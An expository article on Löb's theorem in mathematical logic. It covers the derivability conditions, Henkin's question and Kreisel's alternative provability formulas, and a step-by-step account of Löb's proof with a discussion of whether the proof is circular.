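# Löb's theorem and whether it says more than a tautology about self-referential proof

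## What the theorem says, and the tautologies it is mistaken for

Löb's theorem is a result in mathematical logic about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. Martin Hugo Löb proved it in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (1955), which answered a question that Henkin, also a logician, had posed three years earlier. The usual version is about Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. If PA proves the sentence "if P is provable in PA, then P", then PA proves P. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of this result. Artificial intelligence researchers have since studied the theorem because it bears on whether a program that acts on proofs can trust another program that reasons in the same way.

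On first reading, Löb's theorem looks like a tautology because it is easy to confuse with statements that sound similar in English, such as "whatever PA proves is true" and "PA proves what it proves." Telling these statements apart takes formal tools, most of which Kurt Gödel introduced in 1931.

### Formal systems and proofs

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference. One algorithm decides whether a formula is an axiom, and another decides whether a step obeys a rule. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. The most important rule here is modus ponens, by which B follows from A and A → B. The notation T ⊢ P means that there is a proof of P in the system T.

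PA has symbols for zero, for the successor of a number (written 0′ for 1, 0′′ for 2 and so on), for addition and for multiplication. Some of its axioms are elementary facts such as x + 0 = x. The rest are instances of induction, one for each formula φ: if φ holds of 0, and holds of x′ whenever it holds of x, then φ holds of every number. There are infinitely many of these instances, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* points out, one can still check mechanically whether a given formula is one of them.

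A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves every sentence. A system is therefore consistent exactly when it does not prove a fixed absurdity, written ⊥, which in arithmetic can be 0 = 1. A system is sound if everything it proves is true, which for PA means true of the natural numbers. A sound system is consistent because 0 = 1 is false, but a consistent system can be unsound, though producing a good example requires Gödel's second theorem.

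### Proofs as numbers

The language of PA has no words for sentences or proofs, only for numbers, so Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number. In a toy version of his method, the symbol 0 has the number 1, the equals sign 2, and the successor mark 3. To code a string of symbols, we raise the successive primes 2, 3, 5, 7, … to the numbers of its symbols, in order, and multiply the results. The sentence 0 = 0 then has the code 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. The sentence 0 = 1, which in PA is 0 = 0′, has the code 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ × 7³ = 30,870. Every number factors into primes in only one way, so anyone can recover the string from its code. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so we can code it in the same way, using the formulas' code numbers as the powers.

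Checking a proof now becomes a calculation. There is an arithmetical formula Proof(p, x) that holds exactly when p is the code of a correct PA proof of the sentence with code x, and for any two particular numbers PA proves either that it holds or that it fails. Putting "there is a p such that" in front of this formula gives Prov(x), the formula for "x is the code of a provable sentence". The notation □P abbreviates Prov applied to the code of P, which is an arithmetical sentence meaning that some number codes a PA proof of P.

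PA ⊢ P and □P both translate into English as "P is provable", and most misreadings of Löb's theorem start from confusing the two. PA ⊢ P is a claim a mathematician makes about PA from outside, while □P is a sentence in PA's own language, which can occur as a line of a PA proof or as one half of an implication. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026), a survey for mathematicians, introduces the theorem with this distinction.

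Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, recalls in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb’s Theorem* that mathematical logic taught him to separate five things that people blur together in ordinary speech. For 0 = 0, these are the sentence itself, the fact that zero equals zero, the number that stands for the sentence (90), a PA proof whose last line is 0 = 0, and another PA proof whose last line is □(0 = 0).

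### The diagonal lemma

Once sentences have codes, a sentence can be about its own code. The diagonal lemma makes this precise by stating that for any formula F(x), there is a sentence S such that T proves S ↔ F(the code of S).

Let F(x) be "x is even", and let B(x) be the formula "the code of the sentence that results from putting the numeral for x into formula number x is even". Let k be the code of B(x), and let S be the sentence that results from putting the numeral for k into B(x). Then S is the claim that the code of the sentence that results from putting the numeral for k into formula number k is even. Formula number k is B(x), so that sentence is S itself, and S is the claim that its own code is even. PA can carry out this calculation, so it proves that S holds if and only if the code of S is even. In the toy coding, every formula has an even code because its first symbol contributes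 a factor of 2, so S is true and PA proves it, with no paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* carries out the same construction for an arbitrary F.

Textbooks often describe S as a sentence that "says of itself" that it has the property F. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises caution with that phrase, since the lemma provides only a provable equivalence between S and F(the code of S). The two have the same truth value, but they are different sentences and need not have the same meaning. The lemma yields the sentence Gödel used for his first incompleteness theorem when F is "x is not provable", and the kind of sentence Henkin asked about when F is "x is provable".

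### The derivability conditions

Löb's theorem does not depend on the details of the coding. It needs three facts about □, which logicians call the derivability conditions:

- D1: if T ⊢ P, then T ⊢ □P. An actual proof of P has a code number, and T can verify by calculation that this number codes a proof of P.
- D2: T ⊢ □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). Joining a proof of P → Q to a proof of P and adding one step of modus ponens gives a proof of Q, and T can prove as much.
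- D3: T ⊢ □P → □□P. The verification behind D1 always succeeds, and T can prove this too.

The numbering varies, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on incompleteness swaps D2 and D3. Löb took four clumsier conditions from David Hilbert and Paul Bernays's 1939 textbook and added what is now D3, which he derived from them.

D1 is a rule for passing from one theorem to another. It is easy to misread as the implication P → □P, which is false if P is true but PA has no proof of it. D3 is an implication, and it holds because □P asserts that there is a number with a property that a calculation can check. If such a number exists, the calculation is itself a proof of □P. *Finite Kripke models and provability interpretations in quantified modal logic* (2026) describes how the standard argument for D3 establishes, inside PA, the more general fact that A → □A holds for every sentence A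 of this existential form.

PA satisfies all three conditions. Weaker systems may not, and *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2026) identifies D3 as the condition that can fail in Robinson arithmetic, which is roughly PA without induction. It is partly a philosophical question whether a formula that fails such conditions still expresses provability. According to *On a Theorem by Bezboruah & Shepherdson* (2026), the logician Georg Kreisel firmly believed that such a formula does not.

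### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

The sentence ¬□⊥ expresses the consistency of PA in PA's own language, as the claim that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that PA does not prove ¬□⊥ if PA is consistent. The same holds for any consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic. The theorem rules out only a consistency proof by PA's own means, so it is no reason to doubt that PA is consistent. Gerhard Gentzen proved PA's consistency in 1936 using a form of induction that goes beyond PA.

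Adding □⊥ to PA as a new axiom gives the promised example of a consistent but unsound system. The system is consistent because PA does not prove ¬□⊥. It is unsound because the new axiom is false, since no number codes a PA proof of 0 = 1.

A less well-known consequence is that PA, if consistent, never proves that a sentence is unprovable in PA, although it can confirm that a sentence is provable whenever a proof exists. PA proves ⊥ → P for every P, since anything follows from a contradiction. By D1 it proves □(⊥ → P), and by D2 it then proves □⊥ → □P. The contrapositive is ¬□P → ¬□⊥. So a PA proof of ¬□P, for any P, would yield a PA proof of PA's own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out if PA is consistent.

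### Three statements that sound alike

Here are the theorem and the two platitudes that most resemble it.

- Repetition: if PA ⊢ P, then PA ⊢ P.
- The trivial converse: if PA ⊢ P, then PA ⊢ □P → P.
- Löb's theorem: if PA ⊢ □P → P, then PA ⊢ P.

The statement "if PA ⊢ P, then PA ⊢ P" is a tautology in the strict sense. It has the form "if A, then A", so it is true whatever "PA ⊢ P" means.

The converse of Löb's theorem, that PA proves □P → P whenever it proves P, is trivial. Once PA proves P, one more logical step gives Q → P for any sentence Q, because an implication with a true consequent is true. This step doesn't depend on anything about □P, so PA would prove "if 7 is even, then P" the same way.

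Löb's theorem goes the other way, from PA proving □P → P to PA proving P. Inferring that a consequent is provable because the implication is provable is not valid in general. For example, PA proves P → P even when it does not prove P. The inference in Löb's theorem must therefore depend on the particular antecedent, □P. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the theorem together with its converse: PA proves □P → P if and only if PA proves P.

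Readers can also miss the theorem's content by taking its hypothesis to be that □P → P is true, rather than that PA proves □P → P. As Levine stresses, the hypothesis concerns what PA can prove about itself. Most mathematicians believe that PA is sound, and hence that every sentence it proves is true. If that belief were enough to satisfy the hypothesis, PA would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1. The encyclopedia.com article *Provability Logic* calls the principle that all provable sentences are true "intuitively valid", and describes it as unexpected that a system should prove the corresponding implication only for sentences it already proves.

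A third lookalike is the statement that if PA ⊢ □P, then PA ⊢ P. This is true because PA is sound, so if it proves that some number codes a proof of P, such a number exists. The statement can fail for systems that are consistent but unsound. For example, adding □⊥ to PA gives a system that proves PA is inconsistent, and therefore that it is itself inconsistent, but does not prove 0 = 1. Löb's theorem still holds for that system because it assumes only D1 to D3 and the diagonal lemma, not soundness or consistency.

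### Three examples

Let P be 0 = 0. PA proves 0 = 0, so by the trivial converse it also proves □(0 = 0) → 0 = 0. We can then apply Löb's theorem to conclude that PA proves 0 = 0, but we already knew that. Anyone who tests the theorem only on sentences like this will conclude that it adds nothing.

Now let P be 0 = 1. The sentence "if P is provable, then P" becomes □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, which is true because PA is consistent and the antecedent is therefore false. But PA cannot prove it. Since PA refutes 0 = 1, proving the implication would amount to proving ¬□(0 = 1), the sentence that expresses PA's consistency, and Gödel's second theorem rules this out if PA is consistent. Löb's theorem gives the same result more directly, because if PA proved the implication, it would also prove 0 = 1.

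Goldbach's conjecture (G), which Christian Goldbach put to Leonhard Euler in a letter of 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. It was still open in September 2026, when the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破*, reported that an AI system had proved a weaker statement, in which each of the two summands need only have an odd number of prime factors. Nobody knows whether PA proves G. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □G → G if and only if it proves G, so nobody knows whether PA proves □G → G either.

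Suppose a mathematician wants to first prove in PA the lemma "if Goldbach's conjecture has a proof in PA, then it is true", and look for a proof of the conjecture later. By Löb's theorem, the lemma has a PA proof only if the conjecture does, even though the lemma seems to involve no number theory, only a little confidence in PA. There is also a mechanical procedure for getting from a proof of the lemma to a proof of the conjecture. A crude one is to list all PA proofs until a proof of the conjecture turns up, since the theorem ensures that the search ends. *Arithmetical and set-theoretic semantics of the logic of problems and propositions* (2026) improves on this by extracting, from a formal derivation of the theorem, a computable function that turns a proof of □P → P into a proof of P.

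If the conjecture is false, some even number is a counterexample. PA can verify the counterexample by calculation, so □G → G is equivalent in PA to ¬□G, which PA never proves. If the conjecture is true but unprovable in PA, then □G → G is true because G is true, but PA does not prove the implication.

Goodstein's theorem is an example of that last possibility. It states that certain sequences of numbers, which may grow enormously at first, always reach zero. Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944 by methods stronger than PA, and Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove it. It follows by Löb's theorem that PA does not prove "if Goodstein's theorem is provable in PA, then it holds" either.

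### What "tautology" might mean

Löb's theorem is not a tautology in the sense of being true by its logical form alone, as "if A, then A" is. Replacing □P by P in its hypothesis makes the theorem false, and so does a much subtler replacement. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser defined a variant of provability, in which a sentence is provable if some number codes a proof of it and no smaller number codes a proof of its negation. If PA is consistent, exactly the same sentences are provable in Rosser's sense as in the ordinary one. Yet PA proves that 0 = 1 is not provable in Rosser's sense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. With Rosser's formula in place of □, PA therefore proves "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" without proving 0 = 1, and Löb's theorem is false. The theorem's truth thus depends on how provability is defined, even between definitions that pick out the same sentences.

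The complaint may instead be that the proof is circular, assuming P in order to prove P. This suspicion has some basis, since Löb himself observed that his method, applied to the English sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A", appears to prove any A. Whether the formal argument avoids this fault depends on its individual steps.

Finally, Löb's theorem shows that PA cannot prove □P → P for any sentence P that it does not prove, although each of these implications is true if PA is sound. A critic may accept the theorem and its proof but find it empty, since it seems to lead only to sentences that PA proved anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* itself describes PA as proving □P → P "only in the trivial case" that it already proves P, but the word "only" expresses this limit on what PA can prove. When P is 0 = 1, the limit is Gödel's second incompleteness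 theorem, which few people would call empty.

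## Henkin's question and Kreisel's conflicting answers (1952–1954)

In June 1952 the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published a query from Leon Henkin in its problem section. Gödel had constructed a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. Henkin described a formula with code number q expressing that the formula with code number q is provable, and asked whether this formula is "provable or independent", where independent means that the system neither proves nor refutes it. Halbach and Visser (2014) point out in *The Henkin Sentence* that Gödel's 1931 paper already contained everything needed to ask this, yet nobody did for 21 years. They call the question "almost whimsical" and far from the main lines of research at the time.

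A Henkin sentence is a sentence H such that PA ⊢ H ↔ □H. The diagonal lemma supplies one when F(x) is Prov(x), but some Henkin sentences are trivial. For example, PA proves 0 = 0, and by D1 it proves □(0 = 0), so it proves that they are equivalent. Henkin was asking about a sentence constructed to express its own provability, and it is much less clear whether PA proves such a sentence.

### Why either answer seemed possible

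Gödel's sentence U satisfies PA ⊢ U ↔ ¬□U. If PA proved U, it would prove □U by D1 and ¬□U by the equivalence, and would be inconsistent. If PA refuted U, it would prove □U. Since PA is sound, there would then be a proof of U, and PA would again be inconsistent. So U is independent of PA, and it is true because it is equivalent to its own unprovability.

The same argument does not settle whether PA proves H, because neither answer leads to a contradiction. If PA proves H, then it also proves □H, as the equivalence requires. If PA does not prove H, then □H is false, so H is false too, and a sound system should not prove it. We can exclude only that PA refutes H, since it would then prove ¬□H, and a consistent PA never proves that a sentence is unprovable. Halbach and Visser suggest that Henkin had noticed this, which would explain why he offered only two options.

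The English sentence "This sentence is true" raises a similar problem. We can consistently suppose it true or false, and nothing else seems to settle which it is. Arithmetic has a version of this sentence. PA cannot define truth for all its own sentences, but it can for restricted classes, with a formula Tr such that PA ⊢ Tr(P) ↔ P for every P in the class. Grabmayr, Halbach and Ye (2023) observe in *Varieties of Self-Reference in Metamathematics* that 0 = 0 and 0 = 1 are then both equivalent to their own truth, though PA proves the first and refutes the second. Even for a sentence constructed to assert its own truth, whether it is true can depend on the coding and the method of construction. According to Halbach and Visser, nobody in 1952 had reason to expect provability to behave any better.

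For PA, H is provable if and only if it is true, because PA is sound and proves H ↔ □H. This does not hold for every system. *On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences* (2023) makes the general point that the truth of such a sentence does not follow from its provability or unprovability alone. For example, in the unsound system from the previous section, PA with the added axiom □⊥, the new axiom is provable but false, and it is a Henkin sentence of that system because every theorem is.

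### Kreisel's two formulas

Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer "depends on which formula is used to 'express' the notion of provability". He proposed that a formula F(x) expresses provability in a system if, for every sentence P, the system proves F(the code of P) exactly when it proves P. The standard formula Prov(x) meets this criterion for PA, by D1 in one direction and by PA's soundness in the other. Kreisel produced two other formulas that meet the criterion and give opposite answers to Henkin's question. His own examples were complicated. Henkin, who according to Grabmayr and colleagues refereed the paper, suggested simpler ones, which Kreisel mentioned in footnotes.

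Henkin's examples require a term t (an expression that names a number) whose value is the code of a sentence that contains t. The example for the diagonal lemma came close, using the description "the code of the sentence that results from putting the numeral for k into formula number k". If we add a symbol sub to PA's language, where sub(n, m) stands for the code of the result of putting the numeral for m into formula number n, that description becomes the term sub(k, k).

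Let C(x) be the formula "sub(x, x) = sub(x, x) or Prov(sub(x, x))", let c be its code, and let t₁ be the term sub(c, c). Putting the numeral for c into C(x) gives the sentence "t₁ = t₁ or Prov(t₁)". By the definition of sub, the value of t₁ is the code of this very sentence. Now define a new formula, named after the German *beweisbar* (provable):

Bew₁(x): x = t₁ or Prov(x).

Substituting t₁ for x gives back "t₁ = t₁ or Prov(t₁)". So Bew₁(t₁) applies Bew₁ to its own code, and PA proves it immediately because t₁ = t₁ is a law of logic.

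To see that Bew₁ meets Kreisel's criterion, take any sentence P with code n.

- If P is some sentence other than Bew₁(t₁), PA proves n ≠ t₁ by calculation. Bew₁(n) is then equivalent in PA to Prov(n), which PA proves exactly when it proves P.
- If P is Bew₁(t₁), PA proves P, as we have just seen. It also proves Bew₁(n), because n = t₁.

The second example replaces "or" by "and", and equality by inequality. The same method gives a term t₂ whose value is the code of the sentence "t₂ ≠ t₂ and Prov(t₂)". Define:

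Bew₂(x): x ≠ t₂ and Prov(x).

Bew₂(t₂) is the sentence "t₂ ≠ t₂ and Prov(t₂)", which also applies the new formula to its own code. PA refutes it because t₂ ≠ t₂ is a contradiction. To check the criterion, again take a sentence P with code n.

- If P is some sentence other than Bew₂(t₂), PA proves n ≠ t₂, so Bew₂(n) is equivalent in PA to Prov(n), and PA proves it exactly when it proves P.
- If P is Bew₂(t₂), PA refutes P and, being consistent, does not prove it. PA also refutes Bew₂(n), because n = t₂, and so does not prove that either.

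Bew₁ makes an exception to include one sentence that was provable anyway, and Bew₂ makes an exception to exclude one that was not provable anyway. Both formulas therefore define the same set of provable sentences, but Bew₁ yields a provable Henkin sentence and Bew₂ a refutable one.

### Henkin's objection

Henkin reviewed the paper in 1954 and did not accept that either formula expresses provability. Formulas that hold of the same numbers, such as "x is an even prime" and "x = 2", have the same extension but can differ in meaning. On Henkin's reading, the first of Kreisel's formulas means that a sentence either has a proof or is one particular sentence. He called this "a different proposition even though it has the same extension". A formula expressing only that a sentence has a proof should state that some number codes a proof of it, as Prov does. Kreisel's methods gave no indication of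 whether the Henkin sentence for Prov is provable. Henkin thought that a clear account of what a formula expresses would need its own axiomatic theory, perhaps along the lines of Alonzo Church's work on sense and denotation. Halbach and Visser remark that this theory "never materialized".

The two formulas behave very differently in PA even without such a theory. Since PA proves Bew₁(t₁), it proves Prov(t₁) by D1. The extra clause in Bew₁ therefore covers nothing that Prov does not, and PA proves that Bew₁(x) and Prov(x) are equivalent for every x. So Bew₁(t₁) is also a Henkin sentence in the ordinary sense, but it is as trivial an example as 0 = 0, and we cannot infer anything about other Henkin sentences from its provability.

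PA cannot prove the corresponding equivalence for Bew₂, although reasoning outside PA shows that Bew₂ and Prov have the same extension. To prove the equivalence, PA would have to prove ¬Prov(t₂), and it never proves that a sentence is unprovable.

This is also why the argument that PA never refutes a Henkin sentence does not apply to Bew₂. That argument relied on D2, and Halbach and Visser note that D2 fails for Bew₂. PA proves that the sentence Bew₂(t₂) is not provable in the sense of Bew₂. If D2 held, the previous section's argument about unprovability would carry over to Bew₂, and PA would also prove that ⊥ is not provable in this sense. The two formulas agree for ⊥, so PA would prove its own consistency, contrary to Gödel's second theorem.

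Bew₂ shows that Löb's theorem is not true by its form alone, as a tautology would be, because the theorem fails when Bew₂ replaces □, even though Bew₂ has the right extension. PA refutes Bew₂(the code of R), so it proves "if R is provable in the sense of Bew₂, then R", because an implication with a false antecedent is true. Yet PA does not prove R. Rosser's formula had the same effect in the previous section, but Rosser changed the whole definition of provability, whereas Bew₂ is the standard formula with an exception for a single unprovable sentence.

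### How a sentence comes to be about itself

Kreisel's examples have a second oddity, which neither he nor Henkin mentioned. Halbach and Visser credit the logician Craig Smorynski with noticing it first. The usual way to get a Henkin sentence is to choose a provability formula and apply the diagonal construction to it. Henkin's simplified version of the example applies the construction to a different formula, "x ≠ x and Prov(x)", and then defines Bew₂ around the resulting term. The diagonal lemma was not yet a standard tool. Smorynski dates its statement in proper generality in print to 1962.

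If we instead apply the usual construction to Bew₂ itself, we get a new term t₃, whose value is the code of the sentence "t₃ ≠ t₂ and Prov(t₃)". This is not the sentence that Bew₂ excludes, so PA proves t₃ ≠ t₂, and the sentence is equivalent in PA to Prov(t₃). It is therefore an ordinary Henkin sentence, and PA proves it by Löb's theorem. So Bew₂ has one Henkin sentence that PA refutes and another that PA proves. Kreisel had said that the answer depends on the choice of formula, but in his example it also depends on how the sentence comes to refer to itself.

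Halbach (2021), in *Self-Reference in Arithmetic*, illustrates the difficulty with two sentences. Sentence A is "A is identical to A", which is true, and sentence B is "B is identical to A", which is false. Each seems to say of itself that it is identical to A, but A could equally be saying of itself that it is identical to itself.

Halbach suspects that Kreisel and Henkin both took a sentence to ascribe a property to itself when it has the form F(t), where F expresses the property and t names the sentence's own code. By that test, a single sentence can ascribe many properties to itself. For example, t₂ occurs three times in "t₂ ≠ t₂ and Prov(t₂)", counting one occurrence in Prov(t₂). Replacing one, two or all three occurrences with x gives 2³ − 1 = 7 different formulas, and putting t₂ back for x in any of them returns the original sentence. Grabmayr and colleagues prove the general version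 of this and conclude that the test alone may not be enough for genuine self-reference.

Insisting on the usual construction does not rule out a refutable example, because Visser found a provability formula for which that construction also gives a refutable sentence. Bew₂ could exclude only a sentence fixed in advance, so it failed to exclude the new sentence. Visser's formula V(x) means, in effect, "x is not the sentence that the usual construction produces from V, and Prov(x)". A version of the diagonal lemma for formulas allows V to refer to its own code in this way. Let W be the sentence that the usual construction produces from V. PA proves that W is equivalent to V(the code of W). But W is the sentence that V excludes, so PA refutes V(the code of W), and therefore refutes W. As with Bew₂, the exclusion does not affect the extension, because W is not provable anyway. Halbach also reports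 a formula, due to Lavinia Picollo, whose Henkin sentence by the usual construction is neither provable nor refutable. Kreisel's conclusion is therefore correct if we accept his criterion, although his own example did not quite establish it.

Grabmayr and colleagues show that the coding can produce the same effect with no change to the formula Prov. In the toy coding of the previous section, every formula has an even code. Suppose we choose an odd number m, give the sentence Prov(m) the new code m, and leave all other codes alone. Prov(m) now applies Prov to its own code, but PA refutes it, because m was not the code of any formula when we defined Prov. Prov still picks out exactly the provable sentences under the new coding, since the only sentence whose code changed is not provable.

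Grabmayr and colleagues exclude Kreisel's refutable sentences with two requirements. The method for making a sentence refer to itself must use the same basic operations for every formula, and the relation between expressions and their names must be well-founded, so that following names never leads in a circle or goes on without end. They do not think these requirements settle the matter, and they give an example suggesting that more may be needed.

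### What a provability formula has to satisfy

Löb began his 1955 paper by repeating Henkin's point that Kreisel "still leaves open the question" for the standard formula. He then proved that all of that formula's Henkin sentences are provable. Halbach and Visser explain why he could do this without first deciding what it means for a formula to express provability. Kreisel wanted to show that the answer varies, so he needed a criterion sufficient to establish that both of his formulas were genuine provability formulas. This was hard to do, and few people think he succeeded. Löb wanted to show that the answer is always the same, so he only needed conditions that every genuine provability formula satisfies. His answer is unaffected by the fact that the formula x = x, which has nothing to do with provability, also satisfies D1 to D3.

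Kreisel's criterion can also reject formulas that it should accept. For example, PA with the added axiom □⊥ proves that 0 = 1 is provable in that system but does not prove 0 = 1. Under the criterion, the system's ordinary provability formula therefore does not express provability in it, even though the formula means that some number codes a proof.

Kreisel later went to the opposite extreme, holding that a formula failing the derivability conditions does not express provability at all. Visser (2026), in *On a Theorem by Bezboruah and Shepherdson*, speculates that Kreisel changed his mind because he came to see his reply to Henkin as a methodological blunder. Visser does not adopt this later view. He prefers to keep Gödel's second theorem as a statement about formulas that intuitively represent provability, since x = x would otherwise qualify too.

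## Löb's proof and the charge of circularity (1955)

Löb, then at the University of Leeds, answered Henkin in a lecture at the 1954 International Congress of Mathematicians in Amsterdam. The four-page written version appeared in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in June 1955. The journal's anonymous referee suggested two of its best-known features. Löb notes in a footnote that an earlier draft applied his method only to Henkin's sentence, and that the referee suggested the general theorem about any P for which PA proves □P → P. In another footnote, he credits the referee with the suggestion that led to the closing remarks, where the same method produces a paradox in ordinary English.

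### The proof

Löb's argument starts from a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". If PA proved L, it would prove □L by D1, and then P by modus ponens. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □L → □P. By hypothesis PA also proves □P → P, so it proves □L → P. That is equivalent to L, so PA proves L and, by the first step, P.

Here is the same argument with every step written out, in the modern form that Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* also uses. The hypothesis is that PA ⊢ □P → P. Each numbered sentence is a theorem of PA.

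1. L ↔ (□L → P). This is the diagonal lemma, with "if x is provable, then P" as F(x).
2. L → (□L → P). This is one half of line 1.
3. □(L → (□L → P)). By D1, since PA proves line 2, it also proves that line 2 is provable.
4. □L → □(□L → P). By D2 and modus ponens, if L is provable, then so is the implication in line 1.
5. □(□L → P) → (□□L → □P). By D2 again, if that implication is provable and its antecedent □L is provable, then P is provable.
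6. □L → (□□L → □P). This chains lines 4 and 5 together.
7. □L → □□L. By D3, if L is provable, then it is provable that L is provable.
8. □L → □P. By propositional logic, line 7 supplies the extra condition □□L in line 6. If L is provable, so is P.
9. □L → P. This combines line 8 with the hypothesis □P → P.
10. L. Line 9 is the right-hand side of line 1, so L follows by modus ponens.
11. □L. By D1, since PA proves L, it also proves that L is provable.
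12. P. This is modus ponens on lines 9 and 11.

Löb's theorem immediately answers Henkin's question. A Henkin sentence H satisfies PA ⊢ H ↔ □H, so PA proves □H → H. This is the theorem's hypothesis with H as P, so PA proves H. Every Henkin sentence for the standard provability formula is therefore provable and, since PA is sound, true. Kreisel's refutable example does not contradict the theorem, because his formula violates D2.

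If P is ⊥, line 1 becomes L ↔ ¬□L, and L is Gödel's unprovable sentence. *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) presents Löb's proof as a straightforward extension of the proof of Gödel's second theorem, with a more general sentence in place of Gödel's.

### Whether the proof assumes its conclusion

An argument is circular in the damaging sense if its conclusion is among its premises. In Löb's proof, P does not appear as a separate line until line 12. Before that it is only part of longer sentences, and PA can prove an implication without proving either half. □P also appears only within implications, as the consequent of line 8 and the antecedent of the hypothesis. PA can prove □P by modus ponens on lines 8 and 11, but the argument never assumes it.

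The proof uses the hypothesis only at line 9, so the first eight lines hold for any sentence P. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, makes this part of the proof a separate result in *Löb's Lemma* and adds the converse of line 8. Since P → (□L → P) is a law of logic, D1 and D2 let PA prove that if P is provable, then so is □L → P, and therefore so is L. PA thus proves □L ↔ □P for every P.

We can use this to test the proof for circularity by letting P be 0 = 1. An argument that assumes its conclusion works equally well for any conclusion, so a circular proof would prove 0 = 1. In Löb's proof, lines 1 to 8 still hold, and PA proves that if L is provable then 0 = 1 is provable. But the proof stops at line 9, which requires PA to prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, and PA does not prove this if it is consistent.

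The other suspicious feature is that L refers to itself. But line 1 states only an equivalence, which PA proves by calculating the result of a substitution, and doesn't assume that L is true or provable. Gödel defended his own sentence in the same way in 1931, writing that such a proposition "involves no faulty circularity" (quoted in Kripke 2020, *Gödel's Theorem and Direct Self-Reference*). His reason was that the sentence is about whatever formula results from a certain substitution, and this formula only afterwards turns out to be the sentence itself. Gödel seemed to concede that a more direct construction might be circular, but Kripke proves that direct self-reference works too.

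The argument produces a PA proof of P that begins with a proof of L. The PA proof then verifies by calculation that a particular number codes that proof of L, which gives □L, and ends with modus ponens. The finished proof therefore mentions the code of a shorter proof that it contains, but it does not have to mention its own code.

Computer verification also makes hidden circularity unlikely, since a proof checker accepts a line only if it follows from what came before. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, used the proof checker Lean to verify a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. Their formalization has about 159,000 lines, 96,000 of which were needed to prove a counterpart of D3 that tracks proof lengths. Löb's argument is short partly because it assumes the derivability conditions.

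### Proving a sentence and assuming it

Yudkowsky's *The Cartoon Guide to Löb’s Theorem* (2008) draws the proof as a ten-step cartoon and then sets the reader an exercise. It uses the deduction theorem, a standard result which states that if PA with an added axiom X proves Y, then PA alone proves X → Y. Löb's theorem seems to say that we can prove P whenever we have □P → P. Applying the deduction theorem then gives:

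PA ⊢ (□P → P) → P, for every P.

By ordinary logic, (X → Y) → Y is equivalent to "X or Y". So PA would prove "□P or P" for every P, and every sentence without a proof would be true. Since there is no proof that 2 = 1, it would follow that 2 = 1. Yudkowsky asks for the exact flaw in this argument.

The flaw is in the word "have". Löb's theorem requires PA to prove □P → P, while the deduction theorem requires a proof of P from PA with □P → P added as an axiom. A sentence can be added as an axiom whether or not PA proves it. For example, if P is ⊥, □P → P expresses the consistency of PA. Adding it to PA gives a system whose axioms are all true, so the system does not prove ⊥, and the deduction theorem does not yield (□⊥ → ⊥) → ⊥. That supposed theorem is equivalent to □⊥, the false claim that PA is inconsistent.

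Yudkowsky wanted readers to find the step of Löb's proof that fails when □P → P is only an added axiom, X. Lines 1 to 8 are theorems of PA, so PA + X proves them too. Using X, it also proves line 9, and then L. The proof fails at line 11, because D1 lets us pass from PA ⊢ L to PA ⊢ □L, but here we know only that PA + X proves L. It follows that PA proves "PA + X proves L", which is weaker than □L. This is step 8 in the cartoon, and Yudkowsky congratulated the first commenter who named it. Another commenter, Larry D'Anna, pointed out that one can equally blame the theorem's loose wording, since its hypothesis was never an assumption inside a PA proof.

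In a discussion under *Löb's Lemma*, Critch gives a small example of the same failure. Let X be ¬□(1 = 0), the statement that PA is consistent. PA + X proves X in one line. If it also proved □X, it would prove that PA proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, which PA can prove, PA + X would then prove that PA is inconsistent, contradicting X. So PA + X proves X without proving □X.

Reinterpreting □ as provability in PA + X would move the error from line 11 to line 9. Line 8 would then show only that P is provable in PA + X, whereas the added axiom covers sentences provable in PA.

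The deduction theorem itself is harmless, and Critch uses it to shorten the derivation of □L → □P. He assumes □L and uses only D2 and D3, which are theorems of PA and so remain available under any assumption. D1 is a rule about what PA proves without assumptions, so it cannot be applied to a sentence derived from an assumption. PA does prove □(□P → P) → □P, in which both the hypothesis and the conclusion of Löb's theorem are claims about provability.

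### A proof from Gödel's second theorem

*Gödel II and Löb's theorem* gives a version of another proof of Löb's theorem that does not mention L. Suppose that PA ⊢ □P → P. Then PA also proves the contrapositive, ¬P → ¬□P, so PA + ¬P proves ¬□P.

PA + ¬P is inconsistent exactly when PA proves P, since deriving an absurdity from ¬P proves P by contradiction. PA can prove this equivalence, so ¬□P amounts to the claim that PA + ¬P is consistent. PA + ¬P has just proved ¬□P, and so has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system that does this is inconsistent. PA + ¬P is therefore inconsistent, and PA proves P.

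This version makes the theorem look less strange. If PA could prove □P → P for a sentence P that it does not prove, then PA + ¬P would be a consistent system that proves its own consistency.

The self-reference now occurs in the proof of Gödel's theorem. Let G be the Gödel sentence of PA + ¬P, which is equivalent to its own unprovability in that system. Proving G in PA + ¬P is the same as proving ¬P → G in PA. If we call this implication L, then G is equivalent to ¬□L. L is therefore equivalent to ¬P → ¬□L, and so to □L → P, the sentence with which Löb's own proof begins.

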